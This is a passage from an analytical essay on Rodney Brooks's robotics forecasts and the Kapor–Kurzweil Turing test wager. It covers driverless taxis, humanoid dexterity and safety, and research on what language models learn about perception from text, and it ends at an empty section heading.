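If Brooks is right, though, and the average ride involves one request for help, 450,000 rides a week would produce about 45 requests a minute. If each took half a minute to answer, some 22 people would be busy at any moment. The company would need a few times that number to cover peaks and shifts, but far fewer than the thousands of drivers an ordinary taxi company would need for as many rides. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, posted in 2025, Brooks called the intervention rate the key metric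 for self-driving cars because it will determine whether they make money. On these rough numbers, even a high rate might be affordable if the help is quick.

A small remote staff can also be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once, a problem human drivers don't have. This happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut spread across San Francisco. Its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that the remote staff fell behind. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Brooks wonders what will happen in the next big earthquake, when the phone network may be down as well.

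His strict definition fairly reflects what companies were promising in 2018, when a self-driving car meant one that would go wherever its owner told it with no further human input, but it is a less fair measure of what the car can do. A remote Waymo worker gives advice when the car is stuck, while the car does its own steering and braking, including in the split second when a child runs into the road. Brooks says such a car falls short of "level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that drives itself under set conditions and never needs a person to take over. But SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving and allows assistance at level 4. It added that distinction to its standard in 2021, three years after Brooks made his forecasts.

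Brooks also applies his definition unevenly. In 2026 he relaxed it for the forecast about fifty cities, so that services with remote staff now count. He still expects to win easily, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in a single year. He has not relaxed it for the forecast about free choice of stops, where doing so might prove him wrong. His forecast that the first limited service would come no earlier than 2021 also depends on the strict definition, because Waymo opened rides without a driver to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. His other defence of the 2032 date is that Waymo decides where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, so passengers don't yet have the free choice he described.

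A Waymo car is a robot with a body, so its success is no evidence that intelligence can do without one. But it handles city traffic most of the time without anything like a human body or a human life. The taxis suggest that robots can arrive much sooner than Brooks expects when the job is narrow enough and someone is available to help with what the robot can't handle.

### Why touch matters

Brooks is more confident in his doubts about robot dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he attacked the plans of companies such as Figure and Tesla, which are building humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect these robots to replace manual workers within decades at lower cost and equal quality. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him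 why they should pay for those when humanoids are about to take over. He has also built and sold more robots than almost any of the people he is criticising.

He starts from a point that the makers of humanoids accept. They give a robot a human shape so that it can take over existing jobs without changes to the workplace, which requires hands about as good as a person's. The standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none strong and durable enough for factories.

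The companies hope that machine learning will do for robot hands what it did for speech, images and language. In those three fields, researchers stopped programming each step and let a network learn the whole process from input to output. Brooks replies that none of these successes began with raw data. Speech systems first cut the sound into short frames and split it by frequency, using methods that engineers had developed to compress telephone calls. Image systems keep neighbouring points together and search for the same pattern everywhere in the picture, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models break text into common fragments and turn each one into a long list of numbers that reflects how people use it.

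In each case, people already knew how to record the signal and reproduce it for someone elsewhere, so they had learned which parts of it mattered. Nobody can yet record a touch and play it back. Brooks concludes that engineers don't know what data to collect.

Brooks cites a 1979 estimate of about 17,000 pressure sensors in the hairless skin of one hand, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to a steady push and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. His most striking evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, though she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles. She fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes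 four times as long.

Companies mostly train humanoids on data that contain none of this. Figure has said that its robots will learn from first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs. Tesla has workers wear camera-equipped helmets and backpacks while they fold shirts or pick things up. The usual alternative is teleoperation, in which a person moves a robot's arms by remote control and a network learns to imitate the recorded movements. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on its limits. The operator feels little or no force, can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them, and gets a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. That is precise enough for folding towels but not for picking up a match.

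Brooks thinks the companies are also trying to learn the wrong thing. They usually train a policy, a rule that maps the current sensor readings to the next movement. He suspects that people follow a plan made of smaller steps and use touch to adjust each one. Someone looking for keys at the bottom of a bag, for example, identifies one object after another by touch until they find the keys. He offers this more tentatively than his complaint about data.

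### How strong is the argument?

Readers raised good objections in the comments beneath the essay. One pointed out that the woman in the video had learned to light matches before she lost her sense of touch, so her trouble doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn the job from other signals. Another mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that Stenger's dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. That fairly answers the claim that humanoids will do every manual job, but her life suggests that a robot without touch could still do many useful things.

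A harder objection is that enough video may make up for the absence of touch, just as language models mastered language from text alone, without experience of what the words refer to. Sceptics had said a machine could never master language this way, and Brooks says in the essay that the models' success surprised him.

A language model learns from text and produces text, but a robot hand has to produce forces, and a video of someone tightening a jar lid doesn't record how hard they gripped. A network might infer some of these forces from how skin flattens or a sponge compresses, but it would be learning from estimates rather than measurements. This criticism applies less to teleoperation, which records the commands sent to the robot's motors and what happened next.

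Brooks seems to agree. When a reader suggested that other sensors could replace touch, he said he had no objection and was claiming only that ordinary cameras alone would not be enough. That claim is much easier to defend than the title of his essay. He also praises work at MIT, where Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove so that the hand copies the movements of the wearer's fingers. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the wearer feels some of the force on the robot's joints. If such a device works well and is cheap enough to use widely, today's humanoids might learn a good deal more dexterity than Brooks expects.

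### The danger of a falling robot

The essay separately argues that the way humanoids walk makes them dangerous. People have springy legs, and their tendons store energy from one step to the next. Most humanoids are stiff and balance with powerful motors that pump energy into the legs whenever the robot begins to tip. The extra energy goes into the ground if the correction works, but if it fails, the robot falls with its metal legs swinging fast and may badly hurt anyone nearby.

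Small humanoids look safe, but the danger grows steeply with size. If every length of a robot is multiplied by *s*, its volume, and so its mass, grows by *s*³. Brooks therefore calculates that a robot twice as tall involves eight times as much energy. That is correct for limbs that swing at the same speed, but too low for a fall. The energy of a fall is weight multiplied by the height of the drop, so a robot that weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far hits the floor with about sixteen times the energy.

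Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized humanoid when it is walking. An emergency stop button, which other industrial robots must have, doesn't remove the danger, because a balancing robot may fall over when its motors lose power. Some companies have begun to make lighter humanoids, but a light robot can't do one of the main jobs people want humanoids to do, which is to hold up a frail person getting out of bed.

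A reader who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, replied that robots can work behind barriers for now, and that 24 months was a conservative estimate for making one safe enough to leave its enclosure in a factory. Brooks was not persuaded. Working behind barriers is a sensible way to sell robots, but it gives up much of the reason for the human shape, which was to fit into places where people are.

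In January 2026, Brooks argued that current training neglects forces and inertia and so leaves robots merely situated. That criticism fits a robot hand trained on video very well. It fits walking less well, because humanoids already measure forces through the soles of their feet, as his essay mentions, and developers usually train them in simulators that include mass and momentum.

Brooks allows one exception, the suction gripper. A suction cup bends to fit whatever it touches, so the controller only has to choose where to put it, and camera data may be enough to train the controller to do that. Suction grippers have improved a great deal since 2018, while jointed hands have improved very slowly.

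### Robots that learn from pictures and instructions

The best evidence against Brooks comes from vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers often build them from networks already trained on pictures and text (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so a robot may be able to follow an instruction about a sponge even if nobody has trained it to handle one.

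Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), an early example, treated movement as a kind of language. It produced a short string of numbers that set how far the robot's arm should move and turn and whether the gripper should close. In more than 6,000 trials, it succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for the previous model. Gemini Robotics, which Google announced in 2025, managed longer jobs such as packing a lunch box. Its average success rate on a set of these jobs was 79%, after extra training on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each.

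Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, tested robots running its π0.5 model (2025) in three homes they had never been in. The model had learned from about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in roughly a hundred homes, along with data from other robots and the web. It first generates the next step as text, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates about a second of movement at a time. In the tests, the robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in jobs that could last ten to fifteen minutes. They often made mistakes, and the company gave partial credit for unfinished jobs. But they did nearly as well with this model as with a version that had trained in the test homes, so unfamiliar rooms were no longer the main difficulty.

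These robots had simple two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch. They would fail Brooks's test of getting around almost any home, since they can't climb a step, but they show that a robot can learn useful housework in a stranger's kitchen through cameras and teleoperation.

In his essay, Brooks points to a harder test, a list of fifteen challenges that Holson had drawn up for humanoids. An eight-year-old can do all of them, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had managed several, including turning a key in a lock and washing a greasy pan, with extra training for each. The company said they succeeded in about half of their attempts. That is impressive just three months after the essay, but not reliable enough for a paid cleaning job.

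All these results come from the companies that built the robots. A more independent test is the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, an open contest with fifty household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26% on a scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks. The gap between that score and the companies' videos is a good reason to view the videos cautiously, although a simulator can disadvantage a robot in ways that a real kitchen doesn't.

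Humanoids have done some paid work. Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina during 2025, and Agility says its robot Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. If these counts are roughly right, Brooks went too far in January 2026 when he wrote that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. But both robots repeated a narrow task, while the companies advertise a general worker. Sci-Tech Today's *Embodied AI Statistics By Funding And Adoption (2026)* (2026), a compilation whose figures are best treated as rough, says that 84% of humanoids in 2025 went to research, education, entertainment or data collection.

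### The data gap

In an August 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the difference between that and the data available to robots a "100,000-year data gap". Someone who read 240 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 12.6 trillion words in that time, which is roughly the scale on which developers train large models. π0.5's 400 hours of housework, also counted day and night, come to less than three weeks.

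The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because robots can also learn from other kinds of data. Most of π0.5's training examples came from sources other than housework by robots of its own kind, and a robot that can already interpret pictures and instructions might need far less practice. But nobody knows how much physical data would be enough, and developers can't download it as they downloaded the web.

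Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data while they work. He gives Waymo as an example. This approach is fairly close to Brooks's view that useful robots will be specialised machines, and it would explain why driverless taxis have come so much further than household robots. Every paid ride adds to Waymo's data, whereas a robot that can't yet do anything useful in a home has to learn from demonstrations that somebody pays for.

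Other assessments are cautious about robots or pay them little attention. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says it is not at all clear that progress in AI will carry over to machines that have to navigate the physical world. In November 2026 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), hosted by Stanford University, published its latest five-yearly report. A summary by Smith (2026), *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists twelve main findings, none of which mentions robots. According to the summary, AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, all of which people can do at a desk. The report also finds that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today, which is a reason for caution about forecasts of slow progress as well as enthusiastic ones.

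Brooks nevertheless made a new forecast in 2025, predicting that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids would stay too dangerous to be close to people unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism. The safety prediction can be graded by whether regulators approve such robots for work among people. "Pathetic" is harder to grade, especially as Brooks has since added that dexterity could improve markedly and still deserve the word. Holson's list would make a better test. Brooks will have been wrong about dexterity if a robot on general sale in 2036 can hang up that shirt in an ordinary bedroom nine times out of ten.

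## Kapor's argument from body, emotion and unwritten knowledge

The judge in a Turing test only reads typed messages, so Brooks's doubts about robot hands don't support Kapor's argument. Kapor had to show that a machine without a body would type the wrong things, and he based his case on what such a machine could not know.

### The argument step by step

*Why I Think I Will Win* is an informal essay, but its main argument breaks down into eight steps:

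1. People have bodies, and perceiving the world and acting in it shape their experience as much as thinking does.
2. Emotion is at least as basic as thought and sets limits on what a person can think.
3. People are conscious and can reflect on themselves.
4. A computer has no body, senses, feelings or awareness, so it can't have human experiences.
5. Most of what people know about physical, perceptual and emotional life is tacit. Nobody has written it down, so books don't contain it.
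6. A machine that learns from books will therefore lack this knowledge.
7. The conversation can turn to anything in human experience, so a smart judge can ask about what the machine doesn't know.
8. The judge will therefore expose the machine.

Kapor also goes directly from the fourth step to the last. He writes that without human experiences a computer "cannot fool a smart judge", and brings in tacit knowledge only afterwards, as an objection to Kurzweil's plan to teach a machine from scanned books. But he gives no support for this direct move, and the argument depends on the steps about tacit knowledge because only they explain why the judge would not be fooled.

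Kapor conceded that he could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both relied on storing and recalling facts. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and in 2023 OpenAI reported SAT scores for its model GPT-4 that add up to 1410 out of 1600. Neither result counts against him, since he had allowed for both, but his reasoning was poor. Much of the SAT consists of unfamiliar passages to interpret and unfamiliar problems to solve, and *Jeopardy!* clues are full of puns. Both tests therefore already required some of the ability to "weave things together in new ways" that Kapor contrasted with recall.

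He was right that the judge has an advantage, since one clear gap is enough to give the machine away. If each well-chosen question has a 2% chance of exposing the machine, its chance of getting through fifty of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. But the judge has this advantage only if the questions test something that people have and the machine lacks.

### Experience, knowledge and talk

Kapor doesn't separate three claims: that the machine has no experience, that it lacks the knowledge experience gives, and that the judge will detect it. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

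Whether the machine has experience matters least to the wager. In *HARD FEELINGS*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad distinguishes the "easy problem" of explaining how organisms can do what they do from the "hard problem" of explaining how they can feel. A typed test measures only what a machine does, and a machine that feels nothing might still write what a person with feelings would write. Harnad has long argued for a tougher test, in which a machine would have to match what people can do with their bodies as well as what they can say. Kapor's points about the body would be directly relevant to that test.

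People can also talk convincingly about things they have never experienced. Stephen Crane was born six years after the American Civil War ended and had never seen a battle when he published his war novel *The Red Badge of Courage* in 1895, yet many readers took him for a veteran. Kapor could reply that Crane had a body and had been in other kinds of danger and excitement. Crane himself thought he had got his sense of the rage of battle from playing football, and a computer has no such experience to draw on. That is a reasonable explanation of how a person fills the gaps that reading leaves, but it doesn't follow that a machine with far more to read would leave gaps that a judge could find.

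Kapor's premise about emotion has a similar problem. The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave good evidence for it in *Descartes' Error* (1994). A patient he called Elliot lost most of his emotional responses after surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot could no longer make sensible decisions, and his career and marriage fell apart. But he still did well on intelligence tests and could hold an ordinary conversation, so a judge who knew him only through typed messages might have noticed nothing wrong. His case shows that emotion can be essential to running a life but not to conversation, though he is an imperfect stand-in for a computer because he had decades of normal feeling to remember.

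Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge requires knowledge that comes out in a live conversation but leaves too little trace in existing text for a machine to learn. If some knowledge is so hard to express that it never affects what anyone writes, it can't help the human foil, the person who takes the test alongside the machine, and the judge can't use it. But if it does affect what people type, it has presumably also affected the enormous amount they have already written, and a machine might learn it from there. Some knowledge may meet Kapor's requirement, but he doesn't give a single question that would bring it out.

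### Polanyi and Dreyfus

Kapor names no philosophers, but his remark that "we cannot say all we know in words" closely resembles a line by Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a bicycle leaning at an angle *θ* and travelling at speed *v*, the curvature needed for balance is *g* tan *θ* / *v*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the rider needs only a quarter of the curvature. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and someone who memorised it would still fall off. Polanyi concluded that the skill and the rule are different kinds of knowledge.

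The bicycle example supports Kapor's premise that much knowledge is tacit, but it fits poorly with his conclusion. If a judge asks how to turn left on a bicycle, most riders will answer that they turn the handlebars to the left. But a rider first steers slightly to the right, which tips the bicycle to the left and starts the turn. A machine that had read about bicycles could answer correctly. The judge might then identify the machine because it knew more, rather than less, than a typical rider can say.

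The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied similar ideas to AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which argued that human intelligence depends on bodily skill and on a background of common sense that nobody could spell out as a list of facts and rules. Even the idea of a chair depends on the human body. Dreyfus later remarked that chairs would be no use for sitting if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's. He and his brother Stuart also studied how people become experts. A learner driver changes gear at whatever speed the instructor names, but an experienced driver no longer follows a rule. This would explain why the expert systems of the 1980s, which relied on written rules, disappointed their investors.

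Dreyfus aimed most of his criticism at symbolic AI, but in 1988 he and his brother Stuart considered neural networks too. They thought a network could learn humanlike associations from its own experience only if it had human needs, emotions and something like a human body. But they set aside the case in which a trainer supplies the associations. A language model is close to that case, because it gets its associations from its training text.

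### French's questions

The cognitive scientist Robert French supplied the sort of question missing from Kapor's essay. In "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test" (1990), he proposed asking about associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. He called these associations subcognitive because they lie beneath conscious thought.

In one of French's games, the judge invents a word and asks each candidate to rate it for various uses on a scale from 0 to 10. How good is "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star? Most people would give the teddy bear a much higher score, because "Flugly" sounds a little like "snuggly" but also contains "ugly". In another game, the judge asks about familiar things in unfamiliar roles, such as how good a pen would be as a weapon. Any one answer proves little, because people differ. The judge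 would therefore put the questions to a group of people beforehand and compare the candidates' ratings with the usual human pattern.

French also suggested timing the answers. People recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster when they have just seen "bread", because the first word brings the second to mind. A judge could measure people's response times for many such pairs in advance and check whether the machine showed the same pattern.

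These questions avoid the dilemma about tacit knowledge. Nobody can fully explain why "Flugly" suits a bear, but everybody can type a number to rate how well it does, so the knowledge affects the conversation even though people can't state it. French thought a machine could give the right pattern of answers only if it had experienced the world as people do. If he was right, Kapor had good reason to expect to win.

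But French thought this was a fault in the test. He imagined islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. Their philosophers decide that a machine can fly only if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats both fail this test. French argued that a Turing test with subcognitive questions likewise detects only human intelligence. Kapor could win his bet on those terms without showing that machines can't be intelligent.

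Peter Turney, a computer scientist at Canada's National Research Council, answered French in 2001, the year before the wager. He wrote a simple program that used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. It rated how well two things went together by comparing how often their names appeared near each other with how common the names were. The program had no body and no experience, but it gave suitable answers to a sample of French's questions. People's writing contained statistical traces of associations that nobody had deliberately recorded.

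Turney tested only a sample, and ordinary text doesn't contain the reaction times needed to answer the timing questions. A machine could still add artificial delays if it knew the pattern, or the test could hide the timing. French later became less sure that a machine would need to live a human life. In a 2012 article in *Science*, he suggested that vast recordings of what people see, hear and say might let a machine answer subcognitive questions.

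### Kurzweil's case and his reply

Kurzweil wrote two essays for the wager. In his opening statement, he agreed with Turing that written language can draw on the full range of human thought, so a test by typed messages is hard. He expected to find a way to pass it by reverse engineering the brain and rebuilding it region by region.

The machine would also need enough computing power. Kurzweil had estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 20 million billion calculations a second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. His figure is two thousand times the one Moravec proposed in *Mind Children*, but if computing power doubles every year, as Kurzweil assumed, making up that difference takes only eleven years.

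Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, agreed with Kapor that people are embodied, but said that machines would have bodies too, in physical or virtual reality. He also agreed that emotion is at least as basic as thought. He considered perceiving emotion and responding to it well the most complex thing people do, and said it would be the main target of reverse engineering. He distinguished how a conscious being behaves from whether it really has an inner life. The Turing test requires only the behavior, and Kurzweil saw no reason why a machine couldn't build a model of itself and its relations with others.

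Kapor also pointed out that the brain interacts closely with the endocrine system, whose hormones affect emotion and thought. A copy of the brain's networks alone might therefore leave out something essential. Kurzweil replied that the endocrine system is vastly simpler than the brain and carries much less information. His answer is reasonable if he is right about the complexity, but a simple system can still have large effects, as hormones do when someone is frightened.

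Kurzweil called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument, but answered that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and watching huge amounts of human interaction over the web. He added that a machine has had no childhood, so it must invent a life and keep the story straight, which is hard even for people. He concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass the Turing test. That seems too strong, since con artists defend invented lives without being smarter than everyone they fool.

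Kurzweil was confident about the date because of his law of accelerating returns. He wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the next thirty years would bring as much change as 140 years at the rate of 2002. He evidently got this total by the most generous method, giving each decade the rate it would reach only at its end (20 + 40 + 80 = 140). With smooth growth, the total is about 101 years. The difference would not have changed his mind, but it shows how much his figures depend on choices he didn't explain.

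### What the developers did instead

Language models have come closest to passing the Turing test. According to Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, GPT-4.5 was strikingly successful at convincing people that it was human in a 2025 experiment. OpenAI trained the model on text, the approach Kapor criticized.

Kurzweil deserves some credit for the general design. He predicted in his reply that future machines would be "biologically inspired" and would rely on recognising patterns, and neural networks fit that description. But the biological inspiration was loose and long predated his reply. An essay in The New York Review of Books explains that Turing had already imagined a machine of neuron-like parts that would become organised through training. Engineers developed that idea without a map of the brain's regions, and nobody reverse-engineered human emotion first.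 The machine also didn't need the virtual body that Kurzweil had predicted.

Kapor's best defence is that developers don't rely on reading alone. After a model has learned from text, they usually have people compare its answers, then adjust it to produce more of the kind people prefer. A person may choose the warmer of two replies to a grieving widow without being able to say what makes it warmer, so the model can learn from knowledge that nobody has put into words. This is fairly close to Kurzweil's prediction that machines would learn by interacting with people, although the interaction consists mostly of judgements about text.

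That defence supports Kapor's premise that books leave things out, but not his conclusion that a judge could easily spot a machine taught from a library. He expected such a machine to be a kind of savant, with a great store of facts and obvious gaps. A machine can apparently fill many of those gaps from ordinary people's writing and their choices between answers, without a body or a human life.

### A religion for clever people?

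Beyond the bet, Kapor also objected to Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" around 2045, when technology will advance so quickly that people who have not merged with it won't be able to keep up. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, a profile for *Fortune*, quotes Kapor: "It's intelligent design for the IQ 140 people". Intelligent design is the doctrine that life is too complex to have arisen without a designer, and its critics regard it as religion presented as science. Kapor said a "religious impulse" also lay behind the singularity, whatever numbers Kurzweil produced to support it. Kurzweil answered that his outlook was about mathematics, not religion.

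The same profile wrongly describes the bet as being about whether a computer can demonstrate human-level consciousness. The bet requires only that judges fail to pick out the machine, and the two men disagree in their essays about whether that would show much about consciousness.

Like Kapor, Cole-Turner sees a resemblance to religion, and in *The Singularity and the Rapture* compares Kurzweil's forecasts with popular evangelical books about the end of the world. One of those writers, Hal Lindsey, expected the events to occur within a generation. Kurzweil has encouraged the comparison himself. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that "we need a new religion" and imagined intelligence spreading until the universe "wakes up", which he said was about as close to God as he could imagine.

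But a forecast can have a religious motive and still be correct. Kapor would have done better to attack the extrapolation itself. O'Keefe reports that one of Kurzweil's favourite examples is the Human Genome Project. Seven years into a fifteen-year plan, scientists had finished only 1% of the work, and critics thought they would fail. Kurzweil points out that 1% doubled seven times is more than 100%. The calculation works because scientists knew roughly how long the genome was, so they could measure how much of it they had finished. Nobody knows how much of the way to human intelligence a given machine has come, and a chart of falling computer prices doesn't show it.

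Kapor's complaint about the singularity also has little bearing on who wins the wager, because a computer could fool the judges in 2029 even if technology still advanced at a pace ordinary people can follow.

In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil recalled predicting in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Searches have found no public comment by Kapor on the wager since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, though he may have made one.

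Kapor remains interested in AI and serves on the steering committee of Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative that aims to spread AI's benefits across society. In December 2025 he argued on the podcast *The Road to Accountable AI* that technologists are too optimistic about solving human problems with technology and pay too little attention to its downsides. He had made a similar complaint about AI researchers in 2002, but he now described AI as a massive wave of disruptive innovation. He said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would probably fail to regulate themselves, because they have such strong incentives to gather wealth and power, and that they would need outside pressure and oversight. The episode's published summary does not mention the bet.

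## What models trained on text know about perception and feeling

Kapor's case depends on the premise that text leaves out most of what people know about physical and emotional life. Researchers can test this by asking language models the questions that psychologists ask people. If a model trained only on text gives the same answers as people, that text must have contained enough information to produce them. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the text may have lacked the knowledge or the model may have failed to learn or use it.

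### How colour gets into text

People choose their words partly because of what they perceive. A novelist might mention a ripe tomato on one page and a red tomato on another without meaning to teach anyone about colour. A reader who had never seen anything could still notice that "ripe" and "red" both appear near tomatoes, cherries and strawberries, and conclude that the two words are related.

Turney's search-engine program relied on statistical traces like these. Two psychologists, van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, worked out which sentences contain them. They used a word embedding, a program that gives each word a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar lists, and trained it on American fiction. To place blue between cold and hot, they subtracted the list for "cold" from the list for "hot", which gives a direction,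 and calculated

cos(hot − cold, blue),

the cosine of the angle between that direction and the list for "blue". A positive value puts blue nearer to hot, and a negative value puts it nearer to cold. They did this for nine colours and 17 pairs of opposites, such as unripe and ripe or calm and angry, and compared the results with ratings from 162 people, 12 of them blind from birth. The program's values predicted the ratings of both groups moderately well.

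They then deleted sentences and trained the program again. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the opposites, such as "the fire was red hot", made no real difference. They also asked people for a word that links each pair, such as "ice" for cold and blue, and deleted the sentences containing the most common answers. This removed 31% of the text and did the most damage. Deleting sentences based on words similar in meaning to the colours and opposites removed 80% of the text but did less damage, so the damage can't have come simply from having less to read. The program had learned mostly from indirect links that writers hadn't intended.

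Kapor reasoned that books can't teach what nobody has written down, but this simple program learned that blue is cold by processing sentences that never say so.

### What people blind from birth know

People born blind know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and they know why, according to the US National Eye Institute (2021). *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) contradicts the philosopher John Locke, who thought that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow and still suppose that yellow was a texture.

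People blind from birth are less reliable about the colours of particular things than about their shape or texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and compared their groupings with those of sighted people. The correlation between the two groups was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean they sorted in the same pattern and 0 that their patterns were unrelated.

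Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, rather than remembering descriptions. If they relied on descriptions, they should have known colour best, because sighted people find it the easiest of the three to put into words. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and wings, but can't infer the colour of a swan or a crow from knowing that both are birds. A language model might do better on colour than the blind participants, because it has probably read many times that swans are white.

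Text also seems to convey some associations in weaker form. Most people judge red to be heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who went blind early in life agree, but less strongly than sighted people.

These studies show that lacking a sense limits a person's knowledge less than Locke expected, but they can't show the same about lacking a body. A blind person who has held a tomato and stroked a cat can use touch to make sense of what other people say about shape, while a model trained only on text has no sense to start from.

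### Sounds, colours and tastes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described pairs of sensations in writing, asked each model to rate how similar the two were from 0 to 1, and compared its average ratings with people's. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples.

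| What the models compared | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human sample agreed at only 0.46. For pitch, the halves agreed at 0.90, so GPT-4 did about as well as anyone could.

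The highest scores are less impressive as evidence about tacit knowledge. The models received colours as web design codes, such as #FF0000 for pure red. These codes state how much red, green and blue a colour contains, so a model could judge similarity partly by comparing numbers. For pitch, the models rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. But any book on music theory explains octaves, and Kapor never denied that a machine could learn what books explain. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its reasons, it cited octaves and ratios.

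Taste and timbre test his premise better. The names "quinine" and "oboe" contain no measurements, and few people could explain why an oboe sounds more like one instrument than another. The models' ratings still resembled people's, but much less closely.

All three models are now outdated, and newer ones may well do better, so the results set a minimum for how much perceptual information a machine can recover mostly from text.

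### Weakest on movement

The most thorough comparison of models with people is Xu, Peng and colleagues' *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). It covers 4,442 words for which psychologists already had ratings from thousands of people on 18 scales. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, have no direct connection with a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body. For example, people rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling. The other five concern movements of the hands, feet, mouth, head and torso. Xu, Peng and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini.

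An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-4's typical correlation with people's ratings was 0.77 on the seven general scales but 0.57 on the scales for senses and movement. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.64 and 0.35. Both models had correlations above 0.90 on whether a word is pleasant, but on foot and leg movements the correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for GPT-3.5.

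People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with an individual person about as well as another person would. The models met that standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

The researchers offer two explanations for the models' weakness on movement. People may seldom describe their movements, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. Both are close to what Kapor had in mind. People rarely write down, for example, which torso muscles they used to reach a high shelf. The ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations.

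### Knowledge that models don't bring up

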